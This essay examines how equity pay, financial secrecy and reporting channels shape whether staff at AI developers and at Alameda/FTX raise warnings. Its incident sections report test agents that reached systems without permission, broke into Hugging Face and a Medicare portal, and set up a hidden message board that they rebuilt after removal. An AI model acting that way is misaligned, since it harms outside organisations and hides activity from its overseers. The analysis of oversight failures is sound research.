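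This answers the objection to the third request well. Reporting that fourteen of a model's forty answers were dangerous wouldn't help a rival build a model either. But sometimes the danger comes from the secret itself. If a new training method makes models hide their reasoning, explaining the problem without describing the method may be hard.

The fourth request is harder to defend because it has no exception for trade secrets. It asks people to avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, but they would have to judge for themselves what is necessary and whether other processes have failed. Saunders suggests a clearer test for whether those processes have failed, which would let employees talk to a reporter if they report a concern and get no reply within 30 days. This would help when a company ignores reports, but not when it replies within 30 days that it disagrees.

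The objection is weakest for confidential reports to a regulator with technical experts. Bullock and Arnold worry that an overly broad law could let disgruntled staff hand technical secrets to competitors, and they favour protecting reports made to government officials and within the company. Their approach leaves out direct warnings to the public, so it depends on a regulator that can understand a report and act on it.

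### Pay in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI employees now have far more equity to think about than most people who see wrongdoing at work. Their stock-based compensation averaged $1.5 million in 2025, when the company had about 4,000 employees, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026). Google's average before it went public was about $250,000, adjusted for inflation. A typical OpenAI employee may get much less than $1.5 million, since very large grants to a few researchers raise the average.

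Comparable figures for ordinary staff at Anthropic are harder to find. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reported in June 2026 that staff at the two companies had cashed out US$14 billion. Anthropic's seven founders, each worth more than US$3.7 billion by Forbes' estimate, have pledged to donate 80 per cent of their wealth. The pledge reduces their personal gain from a higher valuation, but a founder who wants to give more to charity still has a reason to want one.

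Start-up employees usually wait a year for the first quarter of their equity (Walker, 2025, *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*). OpenAI cut the wait to six months in April 2025 and ended it that December. The company wanted new staff to take risks without fearing dismissal before they had received any equity, according to *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025).

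Suppose a researcher receives $4 million in equity that vests evenly over four years, and OpenAI dismisses her after five months. She would get nothing under either earlier rule, but she keeps about $417,000 under the new one. The new rule therefore reduces what a new employee risks by raising an awkward concern, though this researcher would still forfeit almost $3.6 million in unvested equity.

Employees can also sell more often. *OpenAI-Aktie*, a German news article from August 2026, lists three tender offers.

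| Date | Shares sold | Valuation of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | $1.5 billion | $157 billion |
| October 2025 | $6.6 billion | $500 billion |
| August 2026 | About $7 billion | $852 billion |

In the latest sale OpenAI bought the shares itself, and Mint's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion ahead of potential IPO* reports that both current and former employees could take part. That fits what OpenAI told Vox in 2024, though it doesn't show whether outspoken critics could sell on the same terms. In June 2026 the company filed confidentially for a stock market listing, which may not happen until 2027. Once staff can sell on an exchange, OpenAI's control over tender offers will matter much less.

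None of these reports mentions pay that depends on safety, though individual contracts may include it. Such pay would be easy to design badly. For example, a bonus for having few safety incidents would give a team a reason not to report them.

### Three ways equity can discourage a report

Equity could discourage the tester in the earlier example from reporting a problem in three ways.

| Effect | What she stands to lose | What would weaken it |
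|---|---|---|
| Fear of losing earned equity | Up to $2 million in vested shares | A binding promise never to cancel vested shares or exclude critics from sales |
| Reluctance to forfeit future equity | $900,000 in unvested shares | Letting staff keep some unvested shares after a dismissal |
| Interest in a high valuation | $100,000 of her vested shares' value, if a delayed launch lowers it by 5 per cent | Selling vested shares |

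OpenAI's old terms worked mainly by making people afraid of losing equity they had already earned. If the company could also cancel the tester's vested shares after dismissing her, and she was sure it would, her expected loss from the 20 per cent risk of retaliation would rise from $200,000 to $600,000.

Without that power, the figure falls back to $200,000, which was already enough to keep her quiet. OpenAI's reforms of May 2024 removed a large threat, but employees could still lose their unvested equity, which is probably a bigger concern for someone who wants to stay at the company.

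A financial interest in a high valuation can keep employees silent without any threat from the company, even after they leave and can no longer be dismissed. But it doesn't always do so. Markov told Goldman that a large fraction of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity, so he could lose a lot if the lawsuit against the company succeeded, and he still made his declaration.

### Does cashing out make it easier to speak?

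One could reply that many of these employees are already rich enough to risk losing their jobs. An employee who sells vested shares also has less to gain from a high valuation, and the company cannot cancel shares she has already sold.

This is right but leaves out future equity. If OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees had been the only sellers in the October 2025 tender offer, they would have received an average of $1.65 million each. The average stock grant for 2025 was only slightly less, at about $1.5 million, so an employee who had just sold could expect to earn a similar amount by staying another year. A rich employee may decide she doesn't need the money, but it is still a lot to give up to make an awkward report.

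Tender offers could also affect when people speak. An employee who expects to sell shares in August has a reason to wait until September to criticise the company, especially if the company decides who may sell. If the criticism is about a safety problem, a delay of a few weeks could mean the warning comes after the launch.

Kokotajlo and Markov both took a stand while much of their wealth was still in OpenAI shares, so people can speak out without selling first. But colleagues who kept quiet until they had sold their shares, or who never spoke, wouldn't appear in any account of the case. The studies of stock options and fraud also don't show whether selling makes staff more likely to speak out, since they didn't examine what happened after staff sold.

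### How much one case can show about causes

OpenAI's documents show that the company threatened to take away former employees' vested equity if they did not sign exit agreements, and Vox reported that most of them signed. It is much less certain how much criticism the agreements prevented, because some of those who signed may have had nothing critical to say.

One former employee, who had moved to METR, signed the release and later wrote about it in the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. They said that worry about financial penalties for breaking the non-disparagement terms had never affected their decisions, and they were fairly sure it had never occurred to them that OpenAI could take back their equity. They said other pressures had kept them and other researchers from criticising AI developers in public: ordinary confidentiality agreements, the companies' informal power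 to make life harder for critics or their friends, and a wish to seem neutral. They also noted that a non-disparagement clause only matters for criticism based on public information, because confidentiality agreements already forbid the rest.

This is one person's recollection, and people don't always know what influenced them. But the point about confidentiality follows from the contracts, so OpenAI's reforms did little to help a former employee who wanted to publish an internal test result.

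Several former OpenAI employees signed the "right to warn" letter within two weeks of the releases. The threat may have kept people quiet until then, but other events in those weeks could also have prompted the letter. Two leaders of OpenAI's safety work had resigned, one of them publicly criticising the company, and the exit agreements themselves had given people something new to criticise.

The case is even weaker evidence that the exit terms stopped staff from telling their managers about dangerous models. According to the LessWrong post, many current employees didn't know about the terms, so the terms couldn't have deterred them. To test whether equity discourages internal reports, a developer could compare how often staff raise concerns in the months before and after a tender offer, or just before and after large grants vest.

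## Financial information: Alameda, FTX and AI developers selling shares

Equity gives employees a reason to care about their company's finances, but they may know very little about those finances. A tester who knows her employer is running out of money will see a rushed launch differently from one who thinks the company is rich. Nobody seems to have measured how much such knowledge helps at an AI developer. The closest comparison is the cryptocurrency companies Alameda and FTX, where many employees could see the financial problems in 2018 but very few could in 2022.

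Sam Bankman-Fried and Tara Mac Aulay led the group that founded Alameda Research, a trading firm, in autumn 2017. FTX, an exchange where the public could trade cryptocurrency, grew out of it two years later. In November 2022 FTX went bankrupt with billions of dollars of customers' money missing, much of which Alameda had spent. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

### What Alameda's staff noticed in 2018

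In its first months, Alameda was so small that many of its staff could see something was wrong. Former employees said the firm mixed its trading capital with the money it used to pay its bills and kept records that left its profits and losses unclear, according to Fox Business' *Early Alameda staffers quit after battling Sam Bankman-Fried over risk, compliance concerns*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report. Naia Bouscal, a software engineer, recalled "not really knowing how much money we even had".

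According to the journalist Michael Lewis, whose account DL News summarises, Alameda's trading system lost about $14 million in February 2018 alone. An employee also noticed that $4 million of the cryptocurrency XRP had gone missing. Bankman-Fried was sure it would turn up, but the other managers were not, and Alameda stopped trading for two weeks. The Journal instead reports that some XRP transfers arrived late, which cost the firm several million dollars.

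Colleagues asked for proper accounting and risk controls, and Bankman-Fried replied that these would slow trading. When the firm introduced some basic controls, executives found that he had taken dangerous shortcuts and often concealed them, according to Unchained's summary of a TIME report. They offered him $1 million to leave, but he refused. By April 2018 about half the staff had quit, including Mac Aulay.

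Bankman-Fried told the Journal that the group left because of personal disputes and their own lack of productivity, and that Alameda had dealt with the problems they raised. But in documents from 2018 he admitted that nobody had been making sure the trading and accounting were sound.

Within about six months, the people with access had noticed the problem and confronted the man in charge. Some also warned investors and members of effective altruism, a charitable movement that most of the early staff belonged to, though it's unclear how detailed the warnings were. They never went to regulators. At the time Alameda traded only for wealthy investors, some of whom withdrew their money that spring.

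Alexander Pack was also put off by a close look at Alameda. He and his team met its executives more than a dozen times over five or six months while considering an investment. Fortune (2022) lists him among those who saw the warning signs and heeded them.

None of these people could have discovered the later fraud, because FTX didn't exist yet. But their departure probably made the fraud harder to discover, because the dozen or so employees who remained at Alameda were less experienced.

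### Who knew about the customers' money

Christian Drappi was a developer at Alameda for more than a year without knowing that it was using FTX customers' money. Weiss (2023) reports from the trial, in *Inside the meeting where Caroline Ellison came clean to Alameda staff*, that Drappi found out on 8 November 2022. A colleague had read on Twitter that FTX was making a deal with a rival exchange, and asked Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, whether it was true. She confirmed it and explained that FTX was short of customer funds because Alameda had used them to repay loans.

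The next day Ellison told almost all of Alameda's 30 or so employees. Drappi pressed her on who else had known, and she named Bankman-Fried, herself and two senior FTX engineers, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh. An employee who had joined three days earlier secretly recorded the meeting, and Drappi later gave prosecutors a copy.

Other people had seen parts of the problem. Financial Advisor describes the financial ties between the companies as an open secret to some, and mentions a person who raised money from Alameda's investment arm but received the payment from FTX. But a payment like that could have been an ordinary loan, and the recipient couldn't tell from it whose money FTX was using.

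Adam Yedidia, an FTX developer and a friend of Bankman-Fried from university, testified at the trial that he learned in mid-2022 that Alameda owed FTX about $8 billion. He asked Bankman-Fried whether things were all right, and Bankman-Fried told him the company was less secure than it had been. Yedidia stayed until November.

The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2023 that employees at LedgerX, a derivatives exchange that FTX had bought, had found part of the mechanism months before the collapse, in code that let Alameda's balance on FTX fall below zero. LedgerX's head of risk told her manager, who raised it with Singh. The head of risk lost her job that summer.

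Brett Harrison, the president of FTX's American business, had complained about how Bankman-Fried and Singh ran the company, though not about stolen money. According to an April 2023 report by FTX's bankruptcy managers, the company then cut his bonus sharply and one of its lawyers told him to apologise. He refused and later resigned.

### Would open accounts have exposed the fraud?

Almost everyone at Alameda lacked access to the information they would have needed to blow the whistle. When Ellison told the staff in November, one of them recorded her. This doesn't show what they would have done in June, because by November the companies were collapsing and there was little left to protect. The employee who made the recording had also been at the firm for only three days, which left little time to develop any loyalty to it.

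Access to the official accounts would have helped very little. Ellison testified that she prepared seven versions of Alameda's balance sheet for a lender, and that Bankman-Fried chose one that concealed the money Alameda had borrowed from FTX. John Ray, who ran FTX in bankruptcy, wrote of a "complete absence of trustworthy financial information". FTX had outside auditors, but *On the Frontlines* (Pugliese and Chambers, 2023) points out that they gave no opinion on its internal controls.

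Staff would have learned more from seeing how much FTX owed its customers and how much it held for them. If customers' accounts add up to $10 billion and the exchange holds $2 billion, anyone who sees both numbers can see the shortfall without knowing accounting.

But an employee who found the gap would have had nowhere in the company to report it. According to Pugliese and Chambers, neither FTX nor Alameda had an audit committee, board meetings or internal auditors. An internal report was therefore likely to end up with someone involved in the fraud, as the LedgerX report did. Employees could have gone to a regulator or a journalist, but nothing in the public record suggests that Yedidia or the LedgerX staff did so before the collapse.

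Wider access to those two numbers would probably have exposed the fraud sooner, mainly because people who weren't close to Bankman-Fried would have seen them. It would have helped more if employees had also had someone independent to report to. The contrast with 2018 supports this only weakly, because the employees' incentives had changed too. Alameda was losing about half a million dollars a day in February 2018. In January 2022 investors valued FTX at $32 billion, so employees had far more to lose by causing trouble.

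### What private developers tell their staff

American companies that sell shares normally have to register the sale with the SEC and publish detailed accounts. Rule 701 under the Securities Act exempts private companies that pay their staff in shares. If a company issues more than $10 million of shares this way in twelve months, it has to give recipients a summary of the share plan, a description of the risks, and financial statements no more than 180 days old. Employees with options must receive this information before they exercise their options.

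OpenAI's stock-based pay averages $1.5 million for about 4,000 people, which comes to $6 billion a year, or 600 times the threshold. However, a company can rely on other exemptions for some of its staff, including one for wealthy investors, so some OpenAI employees may not receive accounts.

The statements can also be too old or too general to help. A company can use statements dated 31 December until late June, so an employee who receives them in May may not see that the company lost its largest customer in February. The statements may give the total cost of computing, but they don't have to show what share went to safety tests.

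Companies usually also give staff some financial information during a tender offer, because American rules require the offer to stay open for at least 20 business days and forbid misleading the sellers. In 2025 Anthropic let current and former staff with at least two years' service sell up to 20 per cent of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. The price valued the company at $61.5 billion. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported that by February 2026 Anthropic was planning another sale at a valuation of at least $350 billion. Employees could learn from these prices what investors would pay, but not how quickly the company was spending money.

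Companies provide such documents in confidence, and none from OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI appears to be public. The best evidence about OpenAI is the former engineer's recollection that it closely guarded its revenue and spending figures. There seems to be no public account of what financial information xAI's staff could see before its parent company, SpaceX, went public in June 2026.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives staff a long talk twice a month and sometimes writes bluntly on Slack, according to *Anthropic被曝9月上市，还要限制员工出售股票* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese-language article that relays reporting by The Information. Amodei said on a podcast in 2023 that he closely restricts a few important secrets and keeps everything else as open as possible. These accounts suggest an open culture, but they don't establish that ordinary staff saw cash balances or computing contracts.

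Staff can also learn about their employer from another company's filings. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, SpaceX's filing disclosed a contract under which Anthropic reportedly pays xAI $1.25 billion a month for computing.

### What a stock-market listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The company had priced them at $83 each, and the offering raised $81.3 billion.

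OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June but is still private. In September Altman called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) links the delay to concerns about AI safety. On 4 November OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company would probably be ready in 2027 (UA.News, *OpenAI may be ready for IPO in 2027, Brockman says*).

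A stock market listing gives the public, including employees, much better financial figures. International Business Times' *When Is Anthropic's IPO?* describes Anthropic's filing of 26 October as the first detailed look at its audited finances. The filing reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, of which $72.4 billion came from an accounting charge linked to the rising value of convertible notes and other financing. The operating loss was only $693 million. An employee who saw just the net loss might have thought the company was close to failure, so staff also need someone who can explain the accounts.

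Some of these figures had already leaked. The press had reported first-quarter revenue of $4.8 billion, and the filings imply about $4.7 billion. In August, Bloomberg had also seen documents with the 2025 results, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets mega-IPO before US Thanksgiving holiday* (2026).

But a listing makes it riskier to show staff unpublished figures. Insider-trading law forbids people from selling shares on the basis of important information that the public lacks. Mint's *Anthropic may require all employees to follow preset stock sale plans* explains that listed companies usually let most staff sell only during set periods after each quarter's results. These companies also have a reason to show unpublished results to few people, since everyone who sees them may have to stop trading.

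Safety information can cause the same problem. If the fourteen dangerous answers in the earlier example would delay a launch worth billions, the tester knows something that could move the share price, and she may not be able to sell her shares until that information is public. A company that wants its staff to be free to sell could show test results to fewer of them.

Anthropic is trying another solution. After an initial period, most of its staff will have to sell shares through preset plans, known as 10b5-1 plans after the SEC rule that covers them. An employee decides in advance how many shares to sell, when and at what price. If she has no inside information when she sets up the plan, she can see unpublished results later and the sale can still go ahead. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that one purpose is to let executives talk more openly with staff.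 Only 13 per cent of the companies in the S&P 100, an index of very large American companies, require or encourage even their directors and top executives to trade exclusively through such plans.

The policy may not work for the employees who know most, because someone who always knows about some unreleased model may rarely be able to set up a selling plan honestly. Employees who do have a plan may also want bad news held until after their next sale.

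It is also too early to tell whether the policy will keep employees sharing information internally. Staff could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day and may sell another 35 per cent after Anthropic publishes its first quarterly results in early 2027. Preset plans become compulsory only after that, and many employees must then wait 60 days before their first sale. On 27 November the finance chief, Krishna Rao, sold shares for about $75 million under a prospectus that named him as a possible seller. His report to the SEC mentions no preset plan, according to the German article *Anthropic Aktie*.

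### What financial figures can reveal about safety

Financial figures can show how much pressure a company is under to launch. According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, almost entirely for computing and infrastructure, and must pay $69.8 billion of that within twelve months. At its third-quarter rate, the company's revenue would be about $67.8 billion a year, slightly less than those payments.

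Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before the listing, and its revenue had grown by 47 per cent in a single quarter, but a long delay to new models could still be very expensive. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that the company's systems are safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Employees who know the company's commitments can ask how long a delay it has planned for.

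Figures could also show whether a safety team received what its company promised. In July 2023 OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team worked on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to that share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned that month and wrote that it had sometimes struggled to get enough. OpenAI then dissolved the team.

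Ordinary company accounts wouldn't have exposed this, because they don't divide computing costs by team. Even with detailed internal records, people could still have disagreed about what OpenAI had promised. Suppose a developer has secured 100 units of computing when it makes the same promise. The team should then get 20 units over four years, or 5 a year if spread evenly. If the company uses 200 units in the first year, the team's 5 units are 2.5 per cent of the total. The company could also give the team 1 unit in the first year and say the rest will come later.

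The Superalignment team knew without seeing any accounts that OpenAI was refusing its requests for computing. Wider access to the accounts would mainly have helped the team's colleagues, who could have checked its complaint and asked executives about it. A developer that promises computing to a team could set a yearly schedule for providing it. Each month, the developer could tell all staff what percentage of the promised amount the team has received, which would reveal very little to a competitor.

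## Warnings inside AI developers: four cases of what was noticed and who was told

In the Superalignment case, people with authority had the information and didn't act on it. Four other cases at AI developers went wrong at different steps between getting access to information and correcting the problem. Most of the evidence comes from former directors, the companies themselves, and lawyers suing the companies, all of whom have a stake in how the events are portrayed.

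### OpenAI's board in 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board was supposed to oversee the company, but its outside directors depended on executives for most of what they knew about it.

Helen Toner, one of the four directors who removed Altman, gave examples on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024. She said the board learned about ChatGPT's release in November 2022 from Twitter. She also said Altman hadn't told the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

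One of those processes was the Deployment Safety Board, a joint group with Microsoft that had to approve releases. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarises an Atlantic article, based on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees, which says the directors discovered that Altman had not been forthcoming about a range of issues, including a breach of the safety board's rules. Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval, and that the directors found out when an employee stopped one of them in the hallway after a six-hour directors' meeting. Nobody had mentioned the test during the meeting.

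The employee had the information, understood it and told someone with authority. But the information reached the board only because the employee happened to meet a director in person and was willing to raise it on the spot.

Later warnings came from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, chief scientist and director, who told three other directors that he didn't think Altman was "the guy who should have the finger on the button for AGI". He testified in 2025 that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and had waited until most directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. Until then he had kept quiet, expecting the other directors to reject what he said.

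The board then made the same mistake with its staff, telling them almost nothing about its evidence. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned and brought Altman back, and he returned within five days. The employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI was preparing a tender offer that valued the company at $86 billion. Nobody can tell whether they would have supported the board if they had seen its evidence.

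OpenAI later hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, Altman's dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Bret Taylor, the new chair of the board, repeated the main conclusion after Toner's interview and said the company was disappointed that she kept returning to the subject.

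These accounts are more compatible than they seem, because a director who believes the chief executive has misdescribed a safety review can lose trust in him even if no current product is dangerous. The published summary explains why the board acted but doesn't settle whether the directors had received accurate information. OpenAI never released the full review.

The board had no source of information independent of Altman. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposes internal audit, which most large listed companies already have. Internal auditors check how well a company manages its risks and report to the board instead of the chief executive. They could also take concerns from staff, so employees wouldn't have to rely on a chance meeting with a director. Schuett admits that internal audit slows work down, that executives can gain control of it,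 and that it depends on auditors who can recognise bad practices. The last problem is probably the hardest at an AI developer, where few people outside the research teams can judge a test of a new model.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who had described scenes of gun violence over several days, and human reviewers then examined it. About a dozen employees discussed the account, and some urged senior managers to contact Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting. The managers decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account the same month.

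On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed two members of her family and six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then killed herself.

OpenAI explained that it refers users to the police only if there is an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. It had not identified credible or imminent planning in June, according to AP's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect* (2026). The company contacted the police after it learned of the attack. Altman later apologised to the town for not contacting the police when OpenAI first flagged the account.

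In this case, several people could read the conversations, and some of them saw a danger and told senior managers. Nothing published so far suggests that anyone stayed silent out of fear. Wider access to the conversations or better protection from retaliation would probably have changed nothing, because the managers already had the warning and disagreed with it.

Who made that decision is now in dispute. Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April 2026. On 2 September, people who had been present at the shooting filed thirty more complaints (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). These plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat of gun violence against real people and recommended telling the police, and that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled them.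 British Columbia has also sued the company (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. He said the investigators and the legal department report to him, and denied that political or public relations considerations played any part. The complaints allege Lehane's involvement "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something their client believes but can't yet prove. In the parts of his statement that Bond quotes, however, Kwon doesn't deny that the investigators recommended a referral. Internal messages could settle this if the court orders OpenAI to hand them over.

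A manager can have good or bad reasons for overruling a specialist. Suppose an investigator thinks a user is dangerous, and a lawyer replies that the conversations name no target, date or weapon. They disagree about the evidence, and the lawyer may be right. But if the investigator is overruled because a publicist says a referral would look bad, the reason has nothing to do with the danger.

OpenAI has since changed the threshold. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that the company had worked with mental health and law enforcement experts "several months ago" to refine its criteria. The new criteria allow for a user who never mentions the target, means and timing of an attack. She wrote that OpenAI would now refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered that account today.

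The letter was dated 26 February 2026, so at least some of this work seems to have come before the attack. Global News asked OpenAI when the changes took effect and got no answer. If the new criteria were already in force, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had banned under the old ones. For example, if it had banned 500 accounts for violent content in the previous year, and each took half an hour to reread, one reviewer would have needed a little over six weeks.

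A referral might not have prevented the attack, since the police already knew Van Rootselaar from earlier mental health calls. But the ban alone did little, because she opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. People at OpenAI had noticed warning signs weeks earlier. The dates below come from two documents that OpenAI published on 26 August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

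| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent used an unauthorised message board, and agents reached the internet without permission | One internal team |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using the board | On-call staff, who let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | The security team opened an incident after an outage | Leaders of the response, who weren't aware of the board |
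| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face reached its height | Apparently nobody |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI asked as a customer whether its own data was affected | Staff who thought OpenAI might be a victim |
| 19 July | A new alert led OpenAI to stop the evaluation | Security staff |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible | The responders, who contacted Hugging Face |
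| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role | The public |

Two groups at OpenAI had seen signs of the message board before the response of 5 July, but the people leading that response didn't know about it. They fixed several security problems, and a rebuild of the affected service happened to erase the board. The evaluations then resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new board.

The warning didn't get from the people who noticed something to the people who could have acted on it. The people who could have acted may also have misjudged what they had seen, because the on-call staff found the board and still thought the evaluation could continue. There is no sign in OpenAI's account that anyone kept quiet to protect a job or shares. A reward for whistleblowers would have done little to help, because the team perhaps didn't realise it had anything to report.

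A shared incident log would have been more useful. If the May team and the June responders had each written three lines in it about what they saw, someone investigating the outage on 5 July could have found both entries by searching for the affected service's name. Restricted access to projects may have made it harder to connect the events, since few staff used the internal model that carried out most of the attack, but OpenAI doesn't name this as a cause.

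OpenAI wrote that "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* overstates this admission. An earlier response might have been another partial repair like the one in early July, which the agents got around within days. To prevent the attack, OpenAI would probably have had to stop the evaluation until it understood why its agents were communicating at all.

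Once OpenAI made the connection, it acted quickly. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work involving that family of internal models, apart from one little-used version that it found and shut down on 29 July. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible.

The record of the early warnings comes from OpenAI itself. METR and the research group Redwood Research published a separate 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Their analysis is informative about the agents during that week, but it can't confirm who at OpenAI knew what in May and June, which is what matters for internal reporting. An outside review of staff messages from those two months would be more informative, and it could also show whether anyone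 had asked for the evaluation to stop.

### The Medicare portal and Anthropic's late discovery

On 18 June 2026 OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about this in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

Those 84 days include two delays. At least 44 days passed before OpenAI knew about the access, so either its monitoring had missed it or nobody had understood the records. OpenAI then took between 10 and 40 days to tell the government, depending on which day in August it found out. Better monitoring could shorten only the first delay, because OpenAI already had the information during the second.

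A company may need some of that time to confirm what happened, because a mistaken report would send a government's security staff looking for a nonexistent intruder. But it can send a short notice first and the details later. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI contacted the company on the same day it found evidence of a link, before it was sure they were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face had already noticed the attack by then, but a fast notice is even more useful to an organisation that doesn't know anyone has been inside its systems.

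The dates don't show whether any employee pressed for an earlier report. The argument for one would have been simple, because nobody needs expertise in AI to see that a system's owner should be told about an intruder.

Anthropic also discovered intrusions late. On 30 July 2026, two weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure, it announced that its models had breached three organisations during evaluations it had set up wrongly, with the earliest cases in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Axios reports that in the weeks after the attack, Meta also said its models had hacked real systems during testing.

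| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When it told those affected or the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20–21 July |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | August | 10 September |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | By 30 July | 30 July |

Comparing the gap of at least three months at Anthropic with the week at OpenAI isn't quite fair to Anthropic, because Hugging Face detected its own intruder and announced it, which gave OpenAI something to match against its records. Without that announcement, OpenAI might have needed longer to connect the alert of 19 July to another company.

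The timing also suggests that the news from Hugging Face led other developers to look harder at their own tests. If so, their records had contained the evidence for some time, but nobody had noticed it. Giving more employees permission to read such records wouldn't have helped much by itself, because a large evaluation can produce more text than anyone will read out of curiosity. Someone has to be assigned to read it, or to check what an automated monitor flags. It would also help if developers told one another about an incident within days, so that each could search for the same pattern.

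### Robinson's argument about culture

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October 2026 after three and a half years. He had helped draft the company's safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Indian Express. He therefore knew the company's tests well and had written much of what it published about them.

In an Atlantic essay titled *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, he agreed with other departing staff that AI developers aren't nearly careful enough. But he wrote, as quoted by Financial Express, that people should "look deeper than specific rules or new laws" and talk about culture. He criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, the practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear. He thought this approach came from people who had succeeded through extreme confidence and expected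 to solve each problem when it arose. If a future system can do irreversible harm, it may be too late to strengthen the safeguards after the first serious problem.

Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports that he wanted developers to rely more on safety experts from other fields, such as nuclear power and aviation. He also thought that before developers build systems much more capable than today's, they need new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching.

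OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It also said it was working more with external evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring. The company did delay training runs after the Hugging Face attack, which partly supports its reply. But that delay came after its agents had broken into another company, which fits Robinson's complaint that OpenAI waits for problems to appear.

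The decision of 27 June fits his argument well. On-call staff found agents communicating where they shouldn't and let the evaluation continue. Perhaps no rule required them to stop it, but people who treated unexplained behaviour as a reason to pause wouldn't have needed one. In an engineering control room where operators expect praise for a needless shutdown, the same alert might have led them to stop.

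Tumbler Ridge fits it less well. Some staff urged a call to the police, but a specific rule, the threshold for referrals, gave managers a reason to refuse. OpenAI says it has since rewritten that rule and would now refer the same case. The second delay in the Medicare case also looks fixable by a rule, such as a requirement to notify a system's owner within three days.

Nuclear power and aviation, the industries Robinson admires, are also full of rules. In the United States, pilots can report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential NASA system, and the aviation regulator usually won't penalise them if they file within ten days. Pilots talk openly about errors partly because this rule makes it safe. Rules like this can help create the culture he wants, although they won't do much at a company where staff expect managers to ignore them.

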